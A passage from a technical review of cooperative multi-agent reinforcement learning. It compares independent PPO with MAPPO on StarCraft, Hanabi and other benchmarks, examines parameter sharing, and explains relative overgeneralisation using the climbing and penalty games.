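Equal tuning effort is harder to arrange. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) gives every algorithm 75 tuning trials on each of three groups of tasks, runs each trial with the same four seeds, and scores the trained agents on unseen layouts. This took 4,500 training runs before the final experiments. Many researchers reuse published settings instead. *ACPO* (2026) takes its baseline settings from Papoudakis and colleagues and uses the MAPPO settings for its own method. This prevents the new method from winning through extra tuning, but the settings were tuned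 in a different codebase and on only one task per environment. The foraging results show that a setting that suits the tuning task can handicap an algorithm on other tasks. It would be safer to tune on several tasks, including at least one where every algorithm can score well above zero.

Five seeds are often too few for researchers to interpret the gaps they care about. IPPO's win rate on *3s_vs_5z* was 72%, plus or minus 43 percentage points. The upper end of that range is above 100%, which suggests that some runs mastered the map while at least one failed badly. Reporting each run's result, rather than only an average, would make this visible. Picking the best of 41 tests also distorts the results, because it ignores how long the agents took to reach that performance and whether they maintained it. IPPO's best test in the small warehouse averaged 19.78 deliveries, but its average over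 all of training was 9.19.

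## Does independent PPO match methods with a centralised critic on StarCraft and Hanabi?

In the EPyMARL benchmark, IPPO won far fewer battles than MAPPO on two StarCraft maps and more on a third. Other comparisons on many of the same maps gave different results. In 2020, IPPO looked much stronger than MAPPO on hard maps, but a year later another team found them almost level. Much of the change appears to have come from how researchers built the centralised critic rather than whether they used one.

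### How SMAC measures success

As in Foerster and colleagues' StarCraft battles, each SMAC agent controls one unit, sees only its surroundings and fights the game's built-in AI. Agents can't send messages. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) divides SMAC's maps into three groups. Symmetric maps give both sides the same units, asymmetric maps give the enemy extra units, and "micro-trick" maps require a particular tactic. In *corridor*, for example, six close-combat units have to block a narrow passage so that 24 smaller enemies can't surround them.

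Most map names list the units by number and type. In *6h_vs_8z*, six hydralisks fight eight zealots, and in *27m_vs_30m*, 27 marines fight 30. In *3s5z_vs_3s6z*, three stalkers and five zealots fight three stalkers and six zealots.

The usual score is the win rate, the percentage of test battles that the team wins. Yu and colleagues ran 32 test battles after each training iteration, scored each run by the median of its last ten win rates, and reported the median over six runs. One win in 32 is about three percentage points, so a score of 96.9% means 31 wins. A run can fail without changing the median. If five runs win 85% of their battles and the sixth wins none, the median is still 85%, and the failure shows up only in the standard deviation of about 32 points.

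### IPPO takes the lead in 2020

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared IPPO with MAPPO on five maps after 10 million training steps. Both algorithms won nearly every battle on the two easy maps, but IPPO did better on the three hard ones. On *corridor*, IPPO won 80% of its battles and MAPPO won none. IPPO won 60% to MAPPO's 8.95% on *6h_vs_8z*, and 90% to MAPPO's 80% on *3s5z_vs_3s6z*. IPPO also beat QMIX on the hard maps and did better than IQL across a wide range of maps.

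The MAPPO scores, however, came from an anonymous September 2020 benchmark manuscript that proposed the algorithm. They reflected someone else's code and tuning, whereas Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tuned IPPO for individual maps.

The borrowed scores can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also compared the two kinds of critic directly in their own code. They replaced IPPO's local critic with one that received the full state, which did substantially worse on several hard maps. This puzzled them, since earlier experiments had shown that access to the full state speeds up QMIX. They suggested that the larger input, or irrelevant information in it, might interfere with learning.

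### A near tie in 2021

Yu and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO themselves on 23 maps, for up to 10 million steps. They gave MAPPO's critic the simulator's state and the agent's own observation, and tested it with and without duplicate features removed. The table shows median win rates on the hardest maps, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO, duplicates removed | MAPPO, duplicates kept | QMIX |
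|---|---|---|---|---|
| *corridor* | 98.4 (3.1) | 100.0 (1.2) | 98.4 (0.8) | 84.4 (2.5) |
| *6h_vs_8z* | 84.4 (33.3) | 88.3 (3.7) | 85.9 (30.9) | 9.4 (2.0) |
| *3s5z_vs_3s6z* | 82.8 (19.1) | 84.4 (34.0) | 63.3 (19.2) | 82.8 (5.3) |
| *MMM2* | 86.7 (7.3) | 90.6 (2.8) | 87.5 (5.1) | 87.5 (2.6) |
| *27m_vs_30m* | 69.5 (11.8) | 93.8 (2.4) | 85.9 (3.8) | 39.1 (9.8) |

On 22 of the 23 maps, IPPO finished within four points of MAPPO with duplicates removed. The exception was *27m_vs_30m*, the map with the largest team, where MAPPO led by 24 points. They tied on 14 maps, but these ties aren't very informative because both won at least 96.9% of their battles there.

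MAPPO with duplicates removed beat IPPO on all of the other nine maps, which suggests a small but real advantage. That advantage mostly disappears when the critic's input keeps the duplicates. IPPO beat this version on five maps and lost to it on six, although both versions of MAPPO had the same information. Apart from *27m_vs_30m*, the arrangement of the critic's input mattered about as much as whether it included global information.

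The large standard deviations make the remaining differences on single maps hard to interpret. On *6h_vs_8z*, IPPO's median is close to MAPPO's, but its standard deviation is about what it would be if one of six runs had failed completely. On *3s5z_vs_3s6z*, MAPPO with duplicates removed was less consistent than IPPO.

The ranking also depends on when training stops. Yu and colleagues also reported scores at a smaller training budget, where QMIX won 82.8% of its battles on *MMM2*, compared with 51.6% for MAPPO and 26.6% for IPPO. On *3s5z*, IPPO led MAPPO by 84.4% to 71.9% at the smaller budget, but both later reached 96.9%.

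IPPO's deficits in the EPyMARL results were about 80 points on *3s5z* and almost 60 on *MMM2*. A local critic does not generally cause deficits this large, since in the results above they shrank to zero and four points, respectively, with different code and settings and a quarter of the training steps.

### Why did MAPPO improve so much?

MAPPO's win rate on *corridor* rose from 0% in the first paper to 100% in the second. Changing the critic's input from local to global, with the rest of the set-up fixed, changed the win rate by less than two percentage points. Yu and colleagues tested several details that might explain the improvement.

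The critic's input matters most. The state that SMAC supplies describes every unit's position, health and weapon cooldown, but it leaves out which agent the critic is evaluating, which actions that agent can take, and how far it is from its allies and enemies. A critic that received only this state did worse on the harder maps than one that also received the agent's observation. Joining all the agents' observations worked badly, especially with many agents, because the input became so large. The full-state critic that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested appears to resemble the weaker state-only design.

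The missing features matter, which is surprising because all the agents share one reward and so have the same expected return in any given state. In principle, the critic doesn't need information about which agent it is evaluating. The features probably help because they make the value easier to learn. A network could compute the distance between a marine and its nearest enemy from their map positions, but it would first have to learn how.

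Dead units cause another problem. After a unit dies, its agent still receives the team's rewards while the battle continues. Its observation becomes all zeros apart from its identity, but the simulator's state still describes the battle, so a centralised critic receives an unusual mixture of blank and active features on about 20% of training steps. Yu and colleagues replaced this input with zeros and the agent's identity, a method they call death masking. This worked significantly better than leaving the input alone or discarding the steps after a unit's death.

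A local critic gets this treatment automatically because it sees only the dead agent's blank observation. MAPPO without death masking can therefore perform worse than IPPO for a reason unrelated to the value of global information. This may have contributed to the 2020 result if the full-state critic there had no death mask.

Yu and colleagues also rescaled the critic's targets by subtracting a running average of returns and dividing by their running standard deviation. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, a return of 16 becomes a target of 1.5. The algorithm converts the critic's predictions back to the original scale before it computes advantages. This value normalisation never made MAPPO perform worse and often improved it significantly. It was essential in a particle task where returns ranged from below −200 to 0.

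The amount of data per update also differed. Both teams ran eight battles in parallel, but Yu and colleagues collected 400 steps from each before updating, while the 2020 experiments collected 64 or 128. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO performs poorly when its batches are below a critical size.

All of these tests used MAPPO, so they can't show how much IPPO would gain from the same changes. Between the two papers, IPPO improved by 18 points on *corridor* and 24 on *6h_vs_8z*, but dropped by seven on *3s5z_vs_3s6z*. QMIX is also sensitive to its input. Its win rate on *6h_vs_8z* rose from 9.4% to 39.8% when Yu and colleagues added all the agents' observations to the state that the mixing network receives.

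### Hanabi with two to five players

Hanabi is designed around hidden information more than SMAC is, because players can't see their own cards. The team scores up to 25 points by laying down cards of each colour in ascending order, and players can give each other only a limited number of hints. Yu and colleagues added the player's own cards to the input of MAPPO's critic, while IPPO's critic received only the player's observations. They trained for up to 10 billion steps, with at least three runs per setting, and took the scores for VDN from an earlier paper.

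| Players | IPPO, average | MAPPO, average | VDN, average | IPPO, best run | MAPPO, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 | 23.83 | 24.19 | 24.23 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 | 23.71 | 23.87 | 24.01 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 | 23.03 | 23.06 | 23.71 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 | 21.28 | 22.54 | 23.16 |

Independent PPO and MAPPO are practically tied with two players. MAPPO's lead then grows with each extra player, reaching 2.29 points with five. Yu and colleagues conclude that a centralised critic can be crucial, but they don't test why its advantage grows.

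Under the standard rules, players hold five unseen cards each in games of two or three and four each in larger games, so the amount of hidden information can't be the reason. Adding players does increase the number of moves that others make between a player's turns. Yu and colleagues credit each move with all the points the team scores until that player's next turn. Other players make one of the two moves covered by this sum in a two-player game, and four of the five in a five-player game.

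In Hanabi, a player's teammates can see the player's hand and act on it. A critic that also takes the hand as input can better predict their moves, and so can better separate the effect of the player's own move from the effects of theirs. This would make a centralised critic more useful as the team grows.

The best runs of IPPO and MAPPO differ less than their averages. In five-player Hanabi, IPPO's best run was only 0.62 points behind MAPPO's. The local critic therefore seems to make good training runs rarer but not impossible. Tuning may also play a part, since Yu and colleagues list final Hanabi settings only for MAPPO with two players.

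The three-player gap disappeared when Rutherford and colleagues trained IPPO in their own implementation of Hanabi. It averaged 23.83, slightly above the MAPPO score in the table. They didn't report results for four or five players, where the gap is larger. All these scores come from agents playing with their training partners, so we can infer little from them about how the agents would play with strangers.

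### Can a team win without looking?

Ellis and colleagues raised a more basic objection to SMAC. Units always start in the same places and the battles contain little randomness, so a team might win by memorising a sequence of moves. To test this, they trained what they call open-loop policies, in which each agent receives only the time step and its own identity.

When trained with MAPPO, these blind agents matched normal ones on several maps, including *3s5z* and *2s3z*. They did worse than normal agents on *27m_vs_30m* but still won often. With either MAPPO or QMIX, they failed to learn a good policy on only four maps: *corridor*, *6h_vs_8z*, *3s5z_vs_3s6z* and *5m_vs_6m*.

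This makes many of the ties between IPPO and MAPPO even less informative. If every battle unfolds in nearly the same way, a local critic can infer much of the hidden state from how far the battle has progressed. But the three hard maps central to the 2020 dispute are among the four where blind agents failed, so the objection doesn't account for IPPO's strong results there. It applies more to *27m_vs_30m*, the one map where MAPPO had a clear advantage.

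In SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues made three changes to the battles:

- The game draws each team's unit types at random.
- Starting positions are random. The two armies either mirror each other across the map, or the enemy surrounds the team.
- Each unit type has its own sight and attack range, where SMAC used the same ranges for all.

Blind agents couldn't learn a good policy on any of the new maps. Ellis and colleagues also measured how well the time step alone predicts the team values that QMIX learned. Hiding everything else increased the prediction error by at most 7% of the average value on the old maps they tested, but by at least 12% on the new ones.

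They then trained IPPO, MAPPO, QMIX and QPLEX for 10 million steps, with three runs each. IPPO and MAPPO again performed almost identically, this time on maps that can't be won from memory. QMIX was generally the strongest and learned from fewer samples, although MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended. All the algorithms won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal in size, and very few when 20 units faced 23.

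The result was different on SMAX, the simplified StarCraft benchmark, where Rutherford and colleagues found that MAPPO significantly outperformed IPPO over ten runs. They credited the centralised information. SMAX includes both old SMAC maps and random battles in the style of SMACv2, so the type of map doesn't explain the disagreement. SMAX also has a different enemy AI and a different reward, with half the total for damage and half for winning, but neither research team isolated the cause.

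Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, test teams of language models in a survival game where they have to explore, craft tools and fight together. They trained IPPO, MAPPO, PQN with VDN, and HyperMARL-IPPO as baselines. After a billion steps, the best of these earned 17.6% of the available coordination reward on the hardest setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% without any training on the task. The main results table gives only the best trained algorithm for each setting, so it doesn't show how IPPO compares with MAPPO. The agents also receive individual rewards by default, unlike the teams in SMAC and Hanabi.

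### When does a centralised critic help?

The clearest evidence comes from the simulator in *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026), whose designers controlled how much each agent could see. In its battles, a unit sees only a fan-shaped area in front of it, bushes can hide enemies, and an attack hits only what is directly ahead. Lee, Oh and Lee ran IPPO and MAPPO five times each on eight scenarios.

IPPO won more often in three of them (*crossfire*, *vsrangers* and *ambush*), where an agent can judge the situation well from its own view. MAPPO did better in *ribbon*, where the agents start with separate fields of view and enemies can approach from blind spots. After a billion steps, MAPPO won almost every battle there, while IPPO still struggled.

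Suppose an agent can't observe whether an enemy is hiding behind it. The expected return is 0.8 if there is no enemy and 0.2 if there is one. If the two cases are equally likely, a local critic's best prediction is 0.5. An action that makes no difference then gets an advantage of +0.3 in half the battles and −0.3 in the other half. These average to zero, so the updates are noisy but unbiased. A centralised critic that receives the enemy's position can predict 0.8 or 0.2 as appropriate, which gives the action an advantage of zero each time.

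Lee and colleagues measured the critics' accuracy by picking 128 situations from the trained team's battles, playing 128 continuations from each, and comparing the average return with the critic's prediction. MAPPO's critic was substantially more accurate in scenarios that required global information and had little or no advantage elsewhere. Across the eight scenarios, larger advantages in accuracy were associated with larger advantages in return (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.82).

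That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each critic was tested on its own team's battles, and a team that nearly always wins is easier to predict, so good play may have made the critic accurate, rather than an accurate critic improving play. The measure also penalises any local critic, since even the best possible one in the example above would be off by 0.3. A more informative test would train both critics on battles from the same frozen team, then measure how much the difference in accuracy affects learning.

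IPPO's three wins also call for some caution, because the global state in TABX lists all units and terrain without taking any one agent's point of view. The SMAC state is similar, and it was a weak critic input on hard maps. Adding each agent's own observation to the TABX state might narrow IPPO's lead.

Other tasks fit the same pattern. In the particle environment, Yu and colleagues found that IPPO ended with slightly lower scores than MAPPO on the two tasks where one agent knows a goal that another has to reach, but did not fall behind in the same way when the agents only had to spread out over landmarks.

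The comparisons show that good results on most StarCraft maps don't require a centralised critic, but that one with well-designed input can help a great deal when returns depend on something the agent can't see. IPPO's success on SMAC is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on tasks where agents hold different pieces of important information.

Ellis and colleagues built a harder version of SMACv2 that would test this. In its strictest setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can ever see it, so the others have to infer where it is from their teammate's behaviour. MAPPO and QMIX both did much worse under this rule than when every agent could see the enemies in range. The experiment didn't include IPPO.

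## How independent are the baselines when agents share network parameters?

The agents in the IPPO teams that did so well on StarCraft shared one network, so they did not train alone. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used this practice, called parameter sharing, and so did Papoudakis and colleagues for their main results. Each agent's inputs can stay local, but all the agents learn from everyone's experience.

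### One network for the whole team

In EPyMARL, each agent feeds the network its own observation and an identifier, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which agent it is. In a team of three, the second agent's identifier is (0, 1, 0). If some agents have shorter inputs, the code pads them with zeros. The algorithm computes a loss $L_i$ for every agent and uses the total to adjust the single set of weights $\theta$:

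$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L_i$$

After training, each agent receives a copy of the network and runs it on its own observations, so execution is still decentralised.

The identifier lets agents behave differently when they see the same thing. Suppose a team gets 10 only if robot A goes left and robot B goes right, and both have identical observations. Without identifiers, the network must give both robots the same probability $p$ of going left, so the expected reward is $10\,p(1-p)$, which is at most 2.5. If five particular robots out of ten had to go left and the rest right, the chance of success would be at most $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. With identifiers, the network can learn the correct action for each robot.

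Training is centralised even though every input is local, because no agent can compute the sum above by itself. Suppose A's experience alone would raise one weight by 0.3 and B's alone would lower it by 0.1. The weight rises by 0.2 for both agents, so B's network changes in the opposite direction from the one B's experience alone would produce. Robots without a link to each other or to a central trainer couldn't make this update.

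Sharing also gives the network more data. Four robots that play 40 million steps supply a shared network with 160 million samples, while four separate networks would get 40 million each. When one robot makes its first delivery, the update makes the actions that led to it more likely for all four.

### What counts as independent?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call IPPO independent but not MAPPO, because MAPPO has a centralised critic. They acknowledge that IPPO uses centralised training, but "solely through sharing network parameters". In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) classes IPPO as CTDE when agents share weights, because of that sharing. Amato deliberately defines CTDE broadly, to cover any information or coordination that agents have while learning but not while acting.

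The two sides agree on how the algorithm works but differ on whether "independent" describes the inputs to the policy and critic or how the agents train. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses both meanings, listing parameter sharing as a CTDE technique and then defining independent PPO by its local inputs.

Q-learning agents described as independent can also share parameters. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all the agents share one Q-network and one replay buffer, even though the title calls the learning independent. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains one Q-network for a whole population, but describes this as centralised learning with decentralised execution.

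Some researchers use the name IPPO for an algorithm with a centralised critic. Kamthan (2025), in *Learning to Lead Themselves*, trains simulated drones to spread out over targets. Each drone has its own policy network, but the critics receive the full state during training. By Yu and colleagues' definitions, this is MAPPO without shared weights. The critic's input and the sharing of weights are separate choices, which gives four combinations:

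| Critic's input | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Agents that train separately | IPPO as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran it |
| Global | "IPPO" as Kamthan ran it | MAPPO as Yu and colleagues ran it on StarCraft |

Yu and colleagues trained separate networks for one task, Speaker-Listener, because the speaker and listener have different observations and actions. The small gap between IPPO and MAPPO on that task therefore doesn't depend on parameter sharing, but the task has only two agents.

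### What happens when agents stop sharing?

Papoudakis and colleagues trained all nine of their algorithms with and without parameter sharing. Outside the matrix games, the average gain from sharing doesn't appear to be statistically significant, but the effects on single tasks can be much larger. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Task | IQL, shared | IQL, separate | IPPO, shared | IPPO, separate |
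|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, *3s_vs_5z* | 21.15 ± 0.41 | 11.80 ± 1.05 | 19.36 ± 6.15 | 4.26 ± 0.24 |
| Foraging, 10×10, three agents, three items | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Warehouse, Small 4p | 0.14 ± 0.28 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 19.78 ± 3.12 | 5.78 ± 0.42 |

IQL ranked first on *3s_vs_5z* only when agents shared parameters. With separate weights, its return fell by 44%, and QMIX and VDN both had higher average returns. IPPO lost more than three quarters of its return, and MAPPO fell from 18.17 to 4.62 despite its centralised critic. Sharing had no clear benefit on *3s5z*, where IQL and IPPO both scored slightly higher with separate weights, though the differences are within the margins of error.

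Papoudakis and colleagues observed that sharing parameters tends to help most where rewards are rare, which they attribute to each network training on more trajectories. Training agents with separate networks for more steps would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of data. The comparison doesn't fully isolate sharing, because other settings also differed, such as whether IPPO's network had memory in the foraging tasks.

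In the warehouse, IPPO also fell further behind MAPPO without parameter sharing. Robots trained with MAPPO delivered between 5% and 55% more shelves than those trained with IPPO when weights were shared, depending on the warehouse, and at least twice as many in all three warehouses when weights were separate. This is possibly because a shared local critic has already learned from every robot's experience, which may make global information less necessary.

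Yu and colleagues tested sharing on ten StarCraft maps, but only with MAPPO. In the version without sharing, each agent had its own policy network and its own critic. The table shows median win rates on five of the maps:

| Map | MAPPO, shared | MAPPO, separate |
|---|---|---|
| *2s3z* | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| *corridor* | 100.0% | 82.2% |
| *5m_vs_6m* | 89.1% | 44.4% |
| *6h_vs_8z* | 88.3% | 11.4% |
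| *MMM2* | 90.6% | 13.0% |

On *MMM2*, sharing weights made a difference of 78 percentage points, while MAPPO led IPPO by only four. The near tie between the two algorithms on StarCraft therefore applies to agents that share weights. Amato cites Yu and colleagues as saying that IPPO can still perform well when agents train separately. The ablation by Yu and colleagues supports this for easy maps at best, and it used centralised critics.

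### When one network gets in the way

Sharing helps a surprising amount on *MMM2*, where the healer and the fighters have different jobs. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*. They suggest that the units need to act alike, for instance by attacking the same enemies, and that sharing may help agents learn from a team reward.

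Christianos and colleagues expected parameter sharing to work less well when agents have different jobs. In a restaurant run by robots, the cooks don't each need to learn how to chop vegetables, but cooks and waiters have almost no skills in common. To test this, they gave each agent a colour it couldn't see and rewarded it for moving towards the landmark of that colour. Separate networks easily used each agent's reward to learn where to go. A shared network without identifiers couldn't tell the agents apart, so it sent them all to a compromise position. Adding identifiers gave the network the information it needed, but with ten agents, performance still fell sharply at only three colours.

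Christianos and colleagues concluded that the agents were interfering with each other's learning, because updates for one agent damaged what the shared network had learned for others. To test whether the network was too small to hold several behaviours, they widened it so that the number of weights grew in proportion to the number of colours, from about 18,000 for one colour. The wider network still failed to learn the task.

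The way an identifier enters a network helps explain this. For an agent with observation $o_i$, the first layer computes

$$W o_i + w_i + b$$

where $w_i$ is the column of weights that the identifier switches on. Only $w_i$ belongs to agent $i$. In a network whose first layer has 128 units, that is 128 private weights, and updates for any agent can change all the others.

### Sharing within groups

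Christianos and colleagues' solution, selective parameter sharing, divides the agents into groups and trains one network per group. It forms the groups before reinforcement learning begins:

1. All agents act at random, and the algorithm records their observations, actions and rewards.
2. An encoder network receives only an agent's identifier $i$ and produces a short code $z$.
3. A decoder network receives $z$, the agent's observation $o$ and its action $a$, and predicts the reward $r$ and the next observation $o'$.
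4. A clustering algorithm, k-means, groups agents with similar codes.

The encoder and decoder train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid i)}\left[\log p(r, o' \mid o, a, z)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid i)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps the distribution of codes $q(z \mid i)$ close to a standard distribution, $p(z)$. Because the decoder already receives the observation and action, the code helps only by capturing what distinguishes one agent from another, such as which deliveries earn it a reward. In every environment, the resulting groups matched the agents' actual types.

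The table compares the sharing schemes by the highest total return that the agents together reached during training. In the coloured warehouse, robots earn rewards only for shelves of their own colour.

| Task | Separate | Shared, no identifier | Shared, with identifier | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured landmarks, 30 agents, five types with different sensors | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
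| Coloured warehouse, 16 robots, two types | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.30 | 32.27 |
| StarCraft, *MMM2*, ten agents, three types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

Separate networks did well with the landmarks, where rewards are frequent, but failed in the warehouse, where rewards are rare. Selective sharing had the highest average in all three tasks, but its lead over the best alternative is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. Selective sharing scales better than separate training, which was infeasible with 200 agents.

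These experiments used A2C, the single-agent algorithm behind IA2C, and only *MMM2* had a team reward. In the other tasks, individual rewards helped reveal each agent's type. A team reward would reveal less about an agent's type because it also depends on what teammates do. The method also can't separate identical agents that should take on different roles, since they look the same before training. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes HetDPS, which periodically measures the differences between agents during training and regroups them.

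Recent evidence from more realistic tasks is less favourable to sharing. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained MAPPO and two other algorithms with centralised critics on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Sharing often reduced performance, even without added disturbances. In tests on standard benchmarks, it helped only on StarCraft. Papoudakis and colleagues, by contrast, also saw gains in the particle, foraging and warehouse tasks.

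Li and colleagues recommend sharing parameters among homogeneous agents and using separate networks for heterogeneous ones, but it isn't always obvious which kind a team has. Yu and colleagues call agents homogeneous if they have the same observation and action spaces. The traffic lights meet that definition, but Li and colleagues argue that different junctions need different strategies. In *CocoRNA* (2026), where agents divide up the design of an RNA molecule, sharing a policy also appears to have been a slight disadvantage, perhaps because each agent had specialised in its own part. The safest course is to try both shared and separate networks on the task.

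### What an independent baseline has to report

Whether shared weights are a problem depends on what the baseline is for. If a team will train in a simulator and only needs to act without communication, IPPO with shared weights is a reasonable baseline. It can't show how well robots would learn in the field with no central trainer. Before a baseline can stand for agents that train separately, a paper should state:

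- whether the agents share policy, critic or Q-network weights, and whether they have identifiers
- whether they share a replay buffer or the averages used to normalise rewards and advantages
- what the critic receives during training
- how many samples train each network
- whether the researchers tuned the settings for separate networks or copied them from a shared version

The first three answers have to rule out any pooling between agents. If the published baseline shares weights, the paper also needs a run without sharing, because the StarCraft and warehouse results show how far scores can fall.

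Amato points out that even methods with separate networks usually assume agents synchronise their updates. Robots in the field would have to coordinate this among themselves or learn without it.

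## Why can independent learners settle on a worse joint action?

Two independent learners can settle on a joint action with a lower reward than another one, even if both see the full state, train only on fresh data and update at the same time. This can happen because each agent rates its own actions by their average reward against whatever its partner currently tries. Claus and Boutilier studied this problem in 1998 with two small games that researchers still use as tests. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses both games, and *QSIM* (2026), which is about reducing overestimation in multi-agent Q-learning, uses the first.

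Each agent acts once per game. Agent 1 picks a row, agent 2 picks a column, and both receive the payoff in that cell.

| Climbing game | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

| Penalty game | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
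| Agent 1 plays a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1 plays b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays c | k | 0 | 10 |

In the penalty game, k is zero or a negative number that the experimenter chooses.

### From random play to (b, b)

The best joint action in the climbing game is (a, a), which pays 11. Early in training, though, both agents explore more or less at random. Matignon and colleagues work out what agent 1's actions are worth if agent 2 picks each of its own a third of the time:

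$$Q_1(a) = \frac{11 - 30 + 0}{3} = -6.33, \qquad Q_1(b) = \frac{-30 + 7 + 6}{3} = -5.67, \qquad Q_1(c) = \frac{0 + 0 + 5}{3} = 1.67$$

Action c looks best by a wide margin, although agent 1 can never get more than 5 from it. Agent 2's values are slightly different (−6.33, −7.67 and 3.67) because the table isn't quite symmetric, but they also favour c. Both agents therefore move away from a.

Suppose agent 2 plays a with probability $p$ and splits its other choices evenly between b and c. Agent 1's expected payoff is then $11p - 15(1-p)$ for a and $2.5(1-p)$ for c, so a is better only if $p$ is above about 0.61. The same calculation for agent 2 gives a threshold of 0.65. Neither agent has a reason to play a that often unless the other already does.

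The agents don't stay at (c, c) either, as Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) explain in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Once agent 2 plays c reliably, agent 1 switches from c to b to get 6 instead of 5. Agent 2 then switches from c to b to get 7 instead of 6. They stay at (b, b) because an agent that moves to a alone changes the payoff from 7 to −30, so they could reach (a, a) only by moving together.

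Each of these switches requires a predictable partner. If agent 2 still tries a and b occasionally, in equal shares, agent 1 prefers b to c only once agent 2 plays c more than 92% of the time. Otherwise the occasional −30 at (b, a) outweighs the extra point. Agent 2's switch requires agent 1 to play b about 95% of the time. Agents that keep exploring can therefore get stuck partway through the switches, with a payoff of 5 or 6.

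The agents would probably find (a, a) if c didn't exist. Against a partner that picks randomly between a and b, action a is worth −9.5 and b is worth −11.5, so both agents would move towards a. Having c available causes them to move away from a and then towards b, even though neither plays c in the end.

Game theorists distinguish the equilibrium with the highest reward from the risk-dominant one, which is roughly the safer choice for an agent unsure what its partner will do. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes that noisy independent learning tends to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, and lists this as one place where the parallel between games and single-agent learning fails. In a game with two agents, two actions, a shared reward and equal rewards for both mismatches, the safer equilibrium also has the higher reward, so the climbing game needs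 its third action to mislead the agents.

### Relative overgeneralisation and shadowed equilibria

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The climbing game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises, (a, a) and (b, b). Relative overgeneralisation occurs when agents prefer a worse equilibrium because each agent's action in it is a better choice "when matched with arbitrary actions from the collaborating agents" (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018, *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*).

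Matignon and colleagues use a related term, "shadowed equilibrium", for a property of the payoffs. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if one agent deviating from the equilibrium can produce a lower payoff than any single agent could by deviating from that joint action. In the climbing game, one agent deviating from (a, a) or (b, b) can give the team -30, while one agent deviating from (c, c) never gives it less than 0. So (c, c) shadows both equilibria, although it isn't an equilibrium itself.

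The penalty game shows how the two ideas differ. Whenever k is negative, (b, b) shadows the two equilibria with a payoff of 10, because an agent that deviates alone from (b, b) gets 0, while one that deviates alone from (a, a) or (c, c) can get k. Shadowing depends on these worst cases, but an independent learner chooses by average payoff. Against a partner that acts uniformly at random, a averages $(10 + k)/3$ and b averages $2/3$, so b looks better only if k is below −8. With k = −5, the good equilibria are shadowed, but a and c still have higher averages than b. With k = −100, a averages −30, and if the partner splits its other choices evenly, the partner has to play a about 84% of the time before a is the better reply.

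### Why better estimates don't help

The values above are exact, with no estimation noise or distortion from a replay buffer. An agent that learned them perfectly would still choose c, so relative overgeneralisation is different from the problems with stale data.

Policy gradient methods average in the same way. Wei and colleagues show that the gradient for one agent in a team weights each of its actions by the value of the joint action, averaged over the teammates' policies. In the climbing game, when both agents play at random, the average payoff is −3.44, so agent 1's advantages are −2.89 for a, −2.22 for b and 5.11 for c. A policy gradient step therefore makes c more likely, and PPO's clipping limits the size of the step without changing its direction.

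A centralised critic like MAPPO's doesn't change this. It predicts the team's average payoff in a state, which in the climbing game is the same number the local critic learns. Even a critic that also receives all the agents' actions, like MADDPG's, may not be enough. Wei and colleagues tested MADDPG in a game where each of two agents chooses a number. The reward forms a broad, low hill and a narrow, higher peak, and almost everywhere the gradient points towards the hill. MADDPG never reached the higher peak in 50 runs. Its critic can assign a high value to the right pair of actions, but MADDPG trains each policy on its teammate's past actions from the replay buffer, so it still averages over those actions.

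VDN and QMIX have a different limitation. Both require that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, so they assume that an agent's best action in a given state doesn't depend on what its teammates choose. In the climbing game, action a is agent 1's best choice if agent 2 plays a and its worst if agent 2 plays b. No sum or monotonic mixture of per-agent values can represent this dependence.

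Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Negotiated Reasoning* that for a team to provably avoid relative overgeneralisation, each agent has to expect its teammates to follow their optimal policies during training and correctly predict their actual actions during execution. An independent learner can't do either, because it has no model of its teammates. It learns only from what they happened to do, including their mistakes and exploration.

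### Other ways for coordination to fail

Matignon and colleagues identify five coordination problems: shadowed equilibria, non-stationarity, choosing between equally good equilibria, random rewards and teammates' exploration.

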